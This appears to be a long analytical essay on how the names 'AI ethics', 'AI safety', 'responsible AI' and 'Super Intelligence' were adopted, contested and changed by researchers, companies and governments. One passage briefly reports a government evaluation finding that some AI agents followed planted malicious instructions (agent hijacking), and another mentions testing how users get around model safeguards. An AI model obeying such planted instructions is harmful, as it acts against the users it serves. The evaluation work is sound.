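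*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes how companies, universities and governments embraced ethics, most often by writing principles. One count of 36 prominent sets of AI principles found two from 2014 and 16 from 2018, and a broader count in 2019 found 84. Microsoft, Google and IBM published theirs, as did public bodies in Dubai, Japan and Mexico. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop best practices. University teachers also took up the subject, and one list of technology ethics courses has more than 300 entries.

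Nearly all the principles favoured transparency, fairness, privacy and avoiding harm. Green thinks agreement was easy because the principles were abstract. "AI should be socially beneficial", for example, does not settle who should benefit, or what to do when a benefit to one group harms another. None of the 84 sets came from Africa or South America, and hardly any of the bodies that wrote principles could punish anyone for ignoring them.

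### "Ethics washing"

Critics called this "ethics washing", by analogy with whitewashing. They accused companies of adopting the language of ethics to calm the public and avoid regulation, without giving up anything profitable. This is a claim about motives, so the best evidence comes from people who saw the work from inside the companies.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, which included four ethicists. His job was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow. He said that industry representatives wanted a "positive vision" and had the red lines removed, and he called the resulting guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague". Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in December 2019 that companies were paying for research and conferences on "ethical AI"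 as part of an effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Green also cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley, which found that speakers at ethics events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would keep government regulation away.

The companies' actions are weaker evidence about their motives, but they do suggest that the principles had little force. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone project after employees objected, then wrote its AI principles. Several years later it was aggressively seeking new military contracts. In 2019 it announced an outside council on the responsible development of AI. More than 2,500 employees petitioned against one member, who had campaigned against gay and transgender rights, and Google scrapped the council about a week after announcing it. It later fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI team, after a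 dispute over their paper on the harms of large language models.

If companies hoped that principles would prevent all regulation, they failed in the European Union, whose AI Act later banned some uses of AI. A few years' delay may still have been worth a lot to them.

Green compares the companies with biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the biologists presented the remaining risks as a technical problem that only they could judge. He calls what the companies do "boundary-work", because engineers who reduce a question about power to a measurement of bias keep the right to answer it themselves. Gieryn had described scientists protecting their independence in much the same way.

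### Whether critics should give up the word

Some readers said Ochigame's article overlooked the scholars and activists who had first exposed the harms. Several of those scholars, however, agreed with Ochigame and rejected the name "AI ethics". Lilly Irani wrote that "AI ethics is not a movement", and Ruha Benjamin wrote that "many of us do not frame our work as 'ethical AI'". Other critics of technology described their work as refusal, resistance or abolition.

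By then, "ethics" no longer had a clear meaning. Green notes that in practice it could refer to moral justice, a company's values, its legal risk or its compliance with rules. Companies also had far more influence than the critics over which of these meanings the public heard about. But Green also observed that grants, publications and access to policymakers were shifting towards "tech ethics", which drew in scholars who disliked the label. Critics of "AI ethics" avoided the name even though funders liked it, unlike researchers during the AI winters, who had avoided "artificial intelligence" because they feared it would put funders off.

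The legal scholar Elettra Bietti thought that some critics had gone too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), she agrees that ethics washing is real and concludes on moral grounds that company ethics programmes are largely wrong. But she objects to "ethics bashing", her term for treating ethics as nothing more than corporate self-regulation or as a weak substitute for law and political action.

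Her example is surveillance. One person may object that being watched makes people censor themselves, another that it leads to discrimination, and a third that it denies people equal respect. The person worried about discrimination might accept surveillance with strong safeguards, while the person concerned with respect might want to ban nearly all of it. Choosing between those policies takes moral argument, even if nobody calls it ethics. Critics who mock the word "ethics" therefore discredit a kind of argument they need themselves.

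Bietti's point about moral reasoning is convincing, but it is harder to tell how much damage the mockery did. Universities opened ethics institutes and added courses throughout these years, so it does not seem to have put them off. Green warns that critics who abandon the word "ethics" leave it to the companies, while philosophers who defend it may make company ethics look more respectable than it is.

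### Fairness, accountability and transparency

Many computer scientists were already using a more specific name. In 2014 some of them began a series of workshops called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML, which became a separate conference in 2018. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports that it initially focused on fairness in machine learning models and later took in law, policy and philosophy. The new conference was called FAT\*, and the asterisk was presumably there because it was no longer only about machine learning.

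That name lasted about two years. The organisers announced at the 2019 meeting that they would change it, as Veale wrote in a call for papers, *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*. The conference's by-laws (FAccT, 2023) date the switch to "FAccT" to 25 January 2020. On its website, FAccT says it made the change "to support greater inclusion", after a year of consultation and an extensive audit of the new name. It doesn't say what was wrong with the old abbreviation, which was also a common insult.

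This was the simplest kind of relabelling, because it changed the abbreviation but kept the three nouns. Nobody had captured or diluted "FAT*". The change was also easier than most that other fields have attempted, because one organisation owned the name and could replace it everywhere at once.

"Fairness, accountability and transparency" describes the research more clearly than "ethics" does, but technology companies still sponsored FAccT, as they did its main counterpart, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In October 2023, FAccT's steering committee voted for stricter sponsorship rules. Under the by-laws, organisers should now publish how much each sponsor gives and aim to take no more than 20% of the total from any one sponsor. Such rules address suspicions of ethics washing more directly than a new name could.

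### "Responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI"

Metzinger's group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, and Google's short-lived council was meant to promote "responsible" development. "Responsible" describes how developers behave and "trustworthy" describes what they build, but neither word specifies which harms count. As a result, companies can easily adopt both names, and researchers use them in different ways.

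Papers differ on whether "responsible AI" includes AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it as an umbrella term for both AI ethics and AI safety. So does *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which adds that "AI alignment" sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" among the terms that identify a paper as ethics.

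### What each side says the other neglects

The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" did not always suggest rival camps. OpenAI's founders justified starting it in 2015 by citing the existential threat from AI, and Green counts its founding among the industry's efforts to promote "safe and ethical" AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 open letter, held its own conference at Asilomar and produced 23 AI principles.

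Roytburg and Miller call the main complaint from the ethics side the "distraction argument". It holds that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harm that is already happening. Much of that harm falls on marginalised people, who in effect have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. The safety side makes the "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build anything from.

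The distraction argument is stronger for attention than for money. A legislative committee has limited hours for AI, so time spent on extinction leaves less for hiring software. But donors who gave to AI safety because they feared extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics rather than fairness. The scoping argument leaves out some of the most practical work in AI ethics, such as datasheets, which document where training data came from, and model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance. The term "alignment" is not very precise either.

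The two sides also tend to explain failures differently. A safety researcher looking at the biased algorithm in the criminal courts might ask whether its designers had given it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher might ask why a court was using it at all, whose arrest records it had learned from, and how a defendant could appeal. Both sets of questions are reasonable, and answering them takes different training.

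Each name has acquired associations that its users may not intend. Many people in AI ethics associate "AI safety" with effective altruism and longtermism, and Gebru's article for *Wired* was headlined "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that some people dismiss AI ethics as the work of "AI capability deniers" or as non-technical, much as Muehlhauser had dismissed the name "ethical AGI". Critics speak of "safetywashing", the safety counterpart of ethics washing, when companies use test scores as a stand-in for being safe.

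### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and safety or ethics. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed.

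They then linked co-authors, keeping the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. Of these ties, 83.1% connected people in the same camp. If the camps were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, about half of the ties would.

Part of that result follows from the method, because the authors' labels come from the same papers as the ties between them. If two people write two papers together about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, both count as safety researchers and their tie counts as one within safety. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords cannot have co-written one with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because a shared paper's keywords count for both people. Every tie between the camps must therefore involve somebody who has used both vocabularies. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used both, and the 83.1% figure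 evidently depends on assigning them to one side or the other.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the camps depend on a few people to connect them. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these chains. To see how much of this was due to the division, they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels and measured again.

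| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between camps that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between camps that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The dependence on a few authors is real, but most of it has little to do with safety and ethics. Prolific authors connect everybody in a network like this, so they would also connect two groups chosen at random. The last row is better evidence of a gap, since safety and ethics authors are harder to connect than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected in five steps, so ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another.

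Another problem is that the study partly measures which vocabulary researchers use. It counts "explainability" and "AI transparency" as safety keywords, but "transparency" alone as an ethics keyword. A researcher who explains how a model reached a decision could therefore fall into either field, depending on the wording of the abstract.

The co-authorship measurement cannot show that the names keep safety and ethics researchers apart. The two groups also differ in their topics, funders and university departments, and people mostly write papers with colleagues who share all three. Database and graphics researchers presumably seldom write together either, but they aren't considered to be in a schism. The same measurement for two neighbouring fields that have never quarrelled would be a useful comparison. The collection also leaves out journals, preprints and forums, where a good deal of safety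 research appears.

### How often the two sides argue in print

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers. They used every FAccT and AIES paper since 2018 to represent AI ethics and assembled a similar number on AI safety. A language model scored how seriously each paper dealt with the other field and whether it tried to combine the two. It placed 95.4% of the papers in a category the researchers call "disengagement".

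They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether it is deliberate. Somebody who improves image recognition in fog, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial justice. The scores are also rough. The researchers' ratings agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreed well only after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their ratings.

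Among the small remainder, only 32 papers set out to discredit the other field, 26 of them from ethics and six from safety. Another 59 made a real attempt to join the two, 38 of them from safety. Safety papers were also more likely to mention ethics at all (40%) than ethics papers were to mention safety (25%), though "ethics" is such an ordinary word that a passing mention is weak evidence of engagement. The public quarrel therefore seems to involve only a few people, or to take place mostly outside research papers.

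When papers in one field engaged with the other, they often discussed values. About 31% of both the hostile papers and the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Bridging papers might use a safety technique to examine whose values a system should have. Hostile papers expressed doubt that anyone could combine the values of people who disagree into a single target for alignment.

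### Attempts at a shared name

The same two researchers had earlier proposed keeping the name "AI safety" and widening its meaning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that tying the name to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

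A review of 383 AI safety papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found that they covered a wide range of ordinary engineering problems. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or unusual inputs that a program handles badly. The review concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of the work that makes aircraft and medicines safe.

The way the review searched for papers made this result likely. It looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the usual word for a program that copes with noise. The review acknowledges that it also left out the forums where people discuss extinction most. It shows that "AI safety" could reasonably cover a lot of engineering, but not that most people who use the name mean it that way.

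A wide meaning would also bring back the dilution Krueger described. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not want to play down existential risk. But they are umbrella advocates in Hirsch and Levin's sense, and they hope a broader term will attract more people and funding.

Some people from the ethics side have used the name "AI safety" in their own way. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) contains the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University on openness and safety. The contributors came from Mozilla, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Now Institute, which Green lists among the research centres that developed alongside technology ethics. Others have proposed "sociotechnical AI safety" for work that brings social science into the field, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left it out of their 2026 study because they thought its meaning in practice was unclear.

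The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) uses both words in its name, so neither side has to give up its own. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI* that the association's conference attracts a substantial group of technical safety researchers, which FAccT and AIES do not. They surveyed 93 researchers, mainly recruited through the 2026 conference, and interviewed 17 of them. Participants broadly agreed that studies of real people provide valuable evidence about harm from AI, but technical researchers tended to value such studies less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines.

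A joint name had brought these researchers to the same conference, but they still differed over method. People who attend a conference on both subjects are probably more open to the other side than most researchers, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller also noticed that the association's own call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Money and allies

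The split left each side with its own funders. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made grants in technology ethics, and four other donors, including Mozilla and Schmidt Futures, spent $3.5 million between 2018 and 2020 to add ethics to computer science degrees. Companies paid for conferences. AI safety relied more on donors worried about extinction, such as Open Philanthropy. These examples don't show which side received more overall.

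They also do not show that the names attracted the money, since the donors cared about different problems to begin with. *Measuring the Machine* lists financial interests and competition among the causes of the divide but calls it simplistic to blame them alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding and politics may be the main reason for the most hostile exchanges, but leave the question open.

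Having two names may have reduced both sides' influence with governments. Roytburg and Miller complain that the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the risks for policymakers, largely neglects bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address catastrophe. They slightly overstate the contrast. Bo and colleagues point out that the safety report also calls for better records of the harm that deepfakes do. But separate names make it easier for a government to keep one kind of work and drop the other, as Britain did in 2025 when it removed bias from the remit of its AI institute. Work on "molecular manufacturing" had been similarly easy to drop once it had its own section in a bill.

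## When governments change the name: AI safety institutes and "Super Intelligence"

In 2025 and 2026, politicians chose new names that AI researchers had to work under. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute did not concentrate on bias. Researchers had picked the name "AI safety" about ten years earlier, partly because they expected officials to respect it. The United States renamed its own institute in June 2025, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump told the executive branch to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

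| Body | Earlier name | New name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

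### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models, sometimes before companies released them. At the launch it promised to explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. This broad use of "safety" gave people in AI ethics some claim on the institute's attention.

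Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament, he explained that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He wrote that the team focused on serious security risks, such as AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud, rather than on freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department dealt with elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

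Kyle's claim that the priorities had not changed is about half right. The tests the institute published in 2024 mostly concerned chemistry and biology, hacking, and how easily users could get around a model's safeguards. This work fits the word "security", and Kyle could fairly say that it had never centred on bias. But bias had been within the institute's remit, because the government had named it at the launch. Before February 2025, a researcher at the institute who wanted to test whether a model gave men and women different career advice could have cited that promise, but Kyle's statement then gave the institute a good reason to refuse.

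Kyle also announced partnerships with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new criminal misuse team that would study crime and security problems jointly with the Home Office. He listed child sexual abuse among the crimes that AI could enable. These additions do not necessarily mean that the government's priorities had changed, but they involved closer ties to the police and the military than the word "safety" had suggested.

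People worried about extinction lost much less from the renaming than people worried about discrimination. Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility that danger would come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and he called the institute critical to dealing with it. When the institute launched the Alignment Project that July, it asked for research on AI systems that might endanger "collective security", describing a classic AI safety problem in the language of its new name.

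The institute did not apply "security" very strictly either. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, neither of which is an obvious security matter. Ministers could probably have stretched the word to cover bias too if they had wanted to.

The timing suggests one reason why they didn't. Three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, the American vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Some American politicians had come to associate "safety" with censorship, and Kyle's remark about freedom of speech reads more like an answer to them than a description of anything the institute had published, though this is an inference about his motives. If it is right, "safety"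 had acquired a stigma among the officials who mattered most to the institute's chief ally.

### "Standards and innovation" in the United States

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes voluntary technical standards. Joe Biden's administration announced it in November 2023, the same month as the British one. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

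Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would remain the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. It would concentrate on what Lutnick's department called demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and help resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

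The director had left and the research agreement had changed before the new name was announced, so the name cannot have caused those changes. A new administration wanted different work and then chose a name to match. In Britain the new name and the narrower remit came together, but a minister chose both.

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. The old institute had also worked on this weakness, which researchers call agent hijacking. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models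 did. That measurement belonged to the new remit and was also a measurement of bias, though not the kind that AI ethics researchers had wanted the government to study.

A lack of money probably limited the American institute more than its name did. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Both sums date from before the name changes, when the two institutes had almost the same name.

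### A network without "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Within seven months, two of its best-known members had dropped "safety" from their names, though the Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean institutes had kept it. The renamed American institute adopted the initials CAISI, which Canada's institute was already using.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work but not its purpose. A government that fears losing control of AI and one that wants to help its companies sell it both need reliable tests, so they can cooperate on measurement without settling their disagreement. The signatories of the 2015 open letter had come together around "robust and beneficial" in a similar way, though that phrase at least expressed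 a commitment. An outsider reading the network's new name would have trouble guessing that anyone involved considered the technology dangerous.

### How Trump chose "Super Intelligence"

The renaming of the institutes affected a few hundred specialists, but Trump's next change applied to a word that almost everybody used. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the change to a July 2025 speech in which Trump said he disliked anything artificial and called the technology "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network, with "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" among the options. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would use "Super Intelligence", or SI.

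A State Department official then told American diplomats to change every reference to "artificial intelligence" in their documents and remarks. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made the new term policy throughout the executive branch. Under the order, the branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in any applicable setting. Giella reported that Trump later described people who still used "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

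The order gives two main reasons: the technology has far exceeded what people envisioned when "artificial intelligence" first came into use, and today's systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which even listed self-improvement among the subjects to study. Its authors were badly wrong about how long the work would take, but their goals were ambitious. The second reason is better, since a model that finds new mathematics is doing more than copying. But "artificial" never meant that a machine could only copy, just as artificial light is still real light.

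Trump himself thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, or even like a hoax. Lawler reported that leaders in Washington shared the technology executives' worry about public hostility to AI. If that was behind the change, the new name was an attempt to escape stigma, as some of the substitutes for "artificial intelligence" had been during the AI winters. But investors in the late 1980s doubted that AI worked, whereas Lawler points out that most Americans in 2026 agreed with Trump that it was no hoax and were worried for that reason. A name that makes the technology sound more powerful would not reassure them.

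### One legal definition with two names

The order covers letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents whose wording the executive branch controls. It does not change statutes or existing regulations, contracts or grants. It defines Super Intelligence as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. The new term therefore covers the same technologies as the old one and has no legal meaning of its own.

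Section 9401(3), part of a 2020 law on AI research, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", for objectives that people have set. Trump's January 2025 order on American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025) used this definition for "artificial intelligence". Twenty months later he applied it to "Super Intelligence", changing only the name. The law firm Wiley's advice to clients, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), also describes a change of terminology that leaves the scope of federal law as it was.

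The definition is very wide. A film recommender makes recommendations and a spam filter makes decisions about email, so both are plausibly artificial intelligence under the statute, as they are in most textbooks, and therefore Super Intelligence under the order.

Trump did ask for a new definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft one for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition. The deadline was 28 November, but no draft seems to have become public by early December, and Giella was still using the old statutory definition to explain the term on 6 December. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, since the order did not require him to publish it. In any case, only Congress could make a new definition law.

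Wiley also warned that federal wording might diverge from the terms in state laws, international industry standards and companies' own compliance rules. Companies don't need to change their products because of this, but the extra paperwork could become a burden. A firm that sells the same program to a federal agency and to the state of California might have to call it SI in one document and AI in the other, then explain to an auditor that both refer to the same program.

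### What "superintelligence" meant before

*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described Trump's plan, a day after the United Nations speech, as an attempt to rename AI with an existing term of art. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than any person could. Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard word, and his 2014 book of that name defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

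The last part of Bostrom's definition excludes programs that are good at only one thing. He explained that a chess program was therefore not a superintelligence, however well it played. Under the order, even a weak chess program qualifies, because it makes decisions that influence a virtual environment.

Companies had already made the term less precise. Meta named a division after it, and Giella notes that the leading developers define it in slightly different ways. But those definitions still mostly refer to something hypothetical that exceeds human abilities. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the conflict a week before Trump signed the order, so the White House could have known about it.

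The official spelling gives the researchers' term a little protection, because researchers usually write "superintelligence" while the order writes "Super Intelligence". Nobody can hear that difference in a speech, and some articles ignore it in print. Two days after the order, Lawler reported that Trump had made "superintelligence" the government's preferred term, and the headline of Giella's article uses the same spelling.

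This is both capture and dilution. The White House has far more power than a philosopher to decide what a word means in public, and it extended this one to every system the statute covers. American officials had captured "nanotechnology" differently, by adopting a definition that excluded Drexler's machines. "Super Intelligence" still includes the machines Bostrom was writing about, but it also includes nearly everything else that people call AI.

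Trump probably did not mean to take the word away from those who used it as a warning. He had tried "supreme", "superior" and "extreme" first, which suggests he wanted a superlative and would have accepted several others.

### Who uses the new name

Stanciuc reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes on Truth Social favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The vote did not include the old name as an option, and the voters were people who follow Trump. The YouGov poll did include the old name, which won by 53% to 9%, with 38% choosing neither. But that poll came only days after the United Nations speech, when many respondents may not have heard of the idea.

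Two months later, there was little sign that the public had adopted the new name. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reported an analysis by CNN's Harry Enten, who found that "artificial intelligence" led in Google searches in all 50 states over the previous month. Searches measure which term people know rather than which they prefer, but a new name that was catching on should lead in at least one state.

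#### Companies

Technology executives chose the term according to their audience. At the White House on the day of the order, some kept saying "AI" in front of the president, while Elon Musk corrected himself to "SI". Jensen Huang of Nvidia also corrected a slip, saying, "I am going to get good at this." Several companies told Lawler privately that they would use "SI" with Trump and federal agencies, and others did not expect it to catch on anywhere else. One source compared this to the way many oil executives began saying "Gulf of America" after Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico.

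The nanotechnology executives of the 2000s hedged in much the same way, but mainly for investors. The AI companies already have investors, and they use "SI" to stay on good terms with a government that buys from them and may regulate them.

Hendrix reports that Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and that Mark Zuckerberg used the new term in Meta's next earnings call. Zuckerberg's use of the term is weak evidence of the order's influence, because he had already been using "superintelligence" for more than a year.

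#### Federal agencies

Agencies had less choice, and Giella found that officials had mostly complied. NIST, which houses CAISI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term. At a November briefing about a failure that had grounded flights nationwide, a reporter asked whether AI might be involved. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, replied, possibly as a joke, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember."

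Replacing a term on every page is harder than replacing it in a press statement. The State Department's website introduces Pax Silica, an agreement on the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", yet six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names. One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, whose acronym depends on the old term. Some of this is presumably oversight and some is the ordinary difficulty of renaming things, and none of it shows that officials are resisting the change.

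#### California and Congress

Open resistance came from outside the executive branch. *Typos and anger* (Combs, 2026) reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly opposed the change. The day after Trump signed his order, Newsom signed one telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government adopts. California is home to many of the largest AI companies and has its own AI laws, so the old name will remain in considerable official use there.

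Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised in December that Congress would not call AI "SI" starting the following year. He made one exception, for a leading language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". He therefore wanted to keep "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole and "super intelligence" for the few systems that might deserve it.

### Calls to ban superintelligence

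The distinction Lieu wanted to keep matters most to people who want to stop superintelligence from being built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed. The statement depended on the word's narrow meaning, a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. Someone could sign it and still want AI that reads medical scans or translates speech, because neither task needs such a machine.

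Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar demand the same week as Lieu's promise, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the executive order's definition, his ban would cover spam filters. Nobody is likely to read it that way in good faith, but an opponent could now quote an official definition to make the proposal sound absurd. A voter who hears "ban superintelligence" may also reasonably wonder whether it includes the chatbot on their phone.

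The order causes less trouble for the law. Congress can define a term however it likes in a particular bill, and a competent drafter would describe the forbidden systems by their abilities or training rather than rely on a name. The risk would grow if Congress accepted a definition from Kratsios that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the statute. Anyone who then wanted to regulate machines that exceed human ability would need a new word for them, or a qualifier such as "advanced", which is already vague.

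Opinion polls face a similar problem. A month after the order, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which more than half of American voters opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI. If some respondents took "superintelligent" to mean AI in general, the result would partly measure hostility to all AI rather than to the systems campaigners want banned. The effect was probably small, because few people had adopted the new name by then. It would grow if Trump's campaign for the name succeeded, and pollsters would then have to explain what they were asking about.

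The ambiguity already affects diplomacy. On 23 September Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that might hold back innovation in SI. Delegates who knew only Bostrom's meaning would have heard the United States reject international control of machines far more capable than people, while those who had listened to Trump the day before would have heard the administration's familiar objection to regulating AI. A country might well accept one of these positions and not the other.

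Once every AI system is called "super", people who want to discuss the dangerous ones have to specify how capable a system they mean. Even Trump said on 4 December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that." Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against handing society over to AI and doubted that humanity could keep control of superintelligence that was "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The figure is not a serious measurement, but it makes clear that he didn't mean ordinary AI.

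## What name changes do to funding and credibility: the measured evidence

Nobody seems to have measured how a name change affected a whole research field. People who rename a field usually expect the new name to bring money or respect, but they never see what would have happened under the old one. Researchers have measured the effect of names more carefully elsewhere, mainly in the stock market and in survey experiments, and there is one relevant study of nanotechnology grants.

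### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Fields tend to change names when their fortunes are already changing. Some AI researchers adopted other names while funders were losing patience, and companies returned to "artificial intelligence" once neural networks began to work. Funding would have changed around those times even if the names had no effect.

A rise in funding after a name change doesn't show that the new name caused it. Suppose a field receives £30 million a year, changes its name, and receives £45 million two years later. Its leaders will probably credit the name with the extra £15 million. But if a neighbouring field with the same funders kept its name and did nearly as well, the new name may explain little of the increase.

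| | Year of the change | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | £30 million | £45 million |
| Field that kept its name | £30 million | £42 million |

If the renamed field would otherwise have grown as fast as its neighbour, the name can account for at most £3 million of the increase. It accounts for less than that if something else raised funding for the renamed field alone, such as a discovery or a rich donor.

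The comparison can also overstate the gain from a new name if both fields draw on the same budget. Suppose each would have received £43.5 million without the new name, and renaming moved £1.5 million from one to the other. The gap between them is still £3 million, but the renamed field gained only half of that, and total research funding did not change.

### Companies that added or dropped ".com"

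Share prices are easier to study than research budgets because they change daily and can be compared with thousands of others. In the late 1990s, some companies adopted names that ended in ".com" or otherwise suggested the internet. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, measured what happened to their shares around the announcement date.

"A Rose.com by Any Other Name" (2001) found that shares in companies that adopted internet-related names earned average abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. An abnormal return is the actual return minus the return an investor would have expected anyway, so a share that rose 80% when it was expected to rise 6% would have an abnormal return of 74%. Prices showed no sign of drifting back down afterwards, and firms with little involvement in the internet gained about as much as firms that did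 most of their business there.

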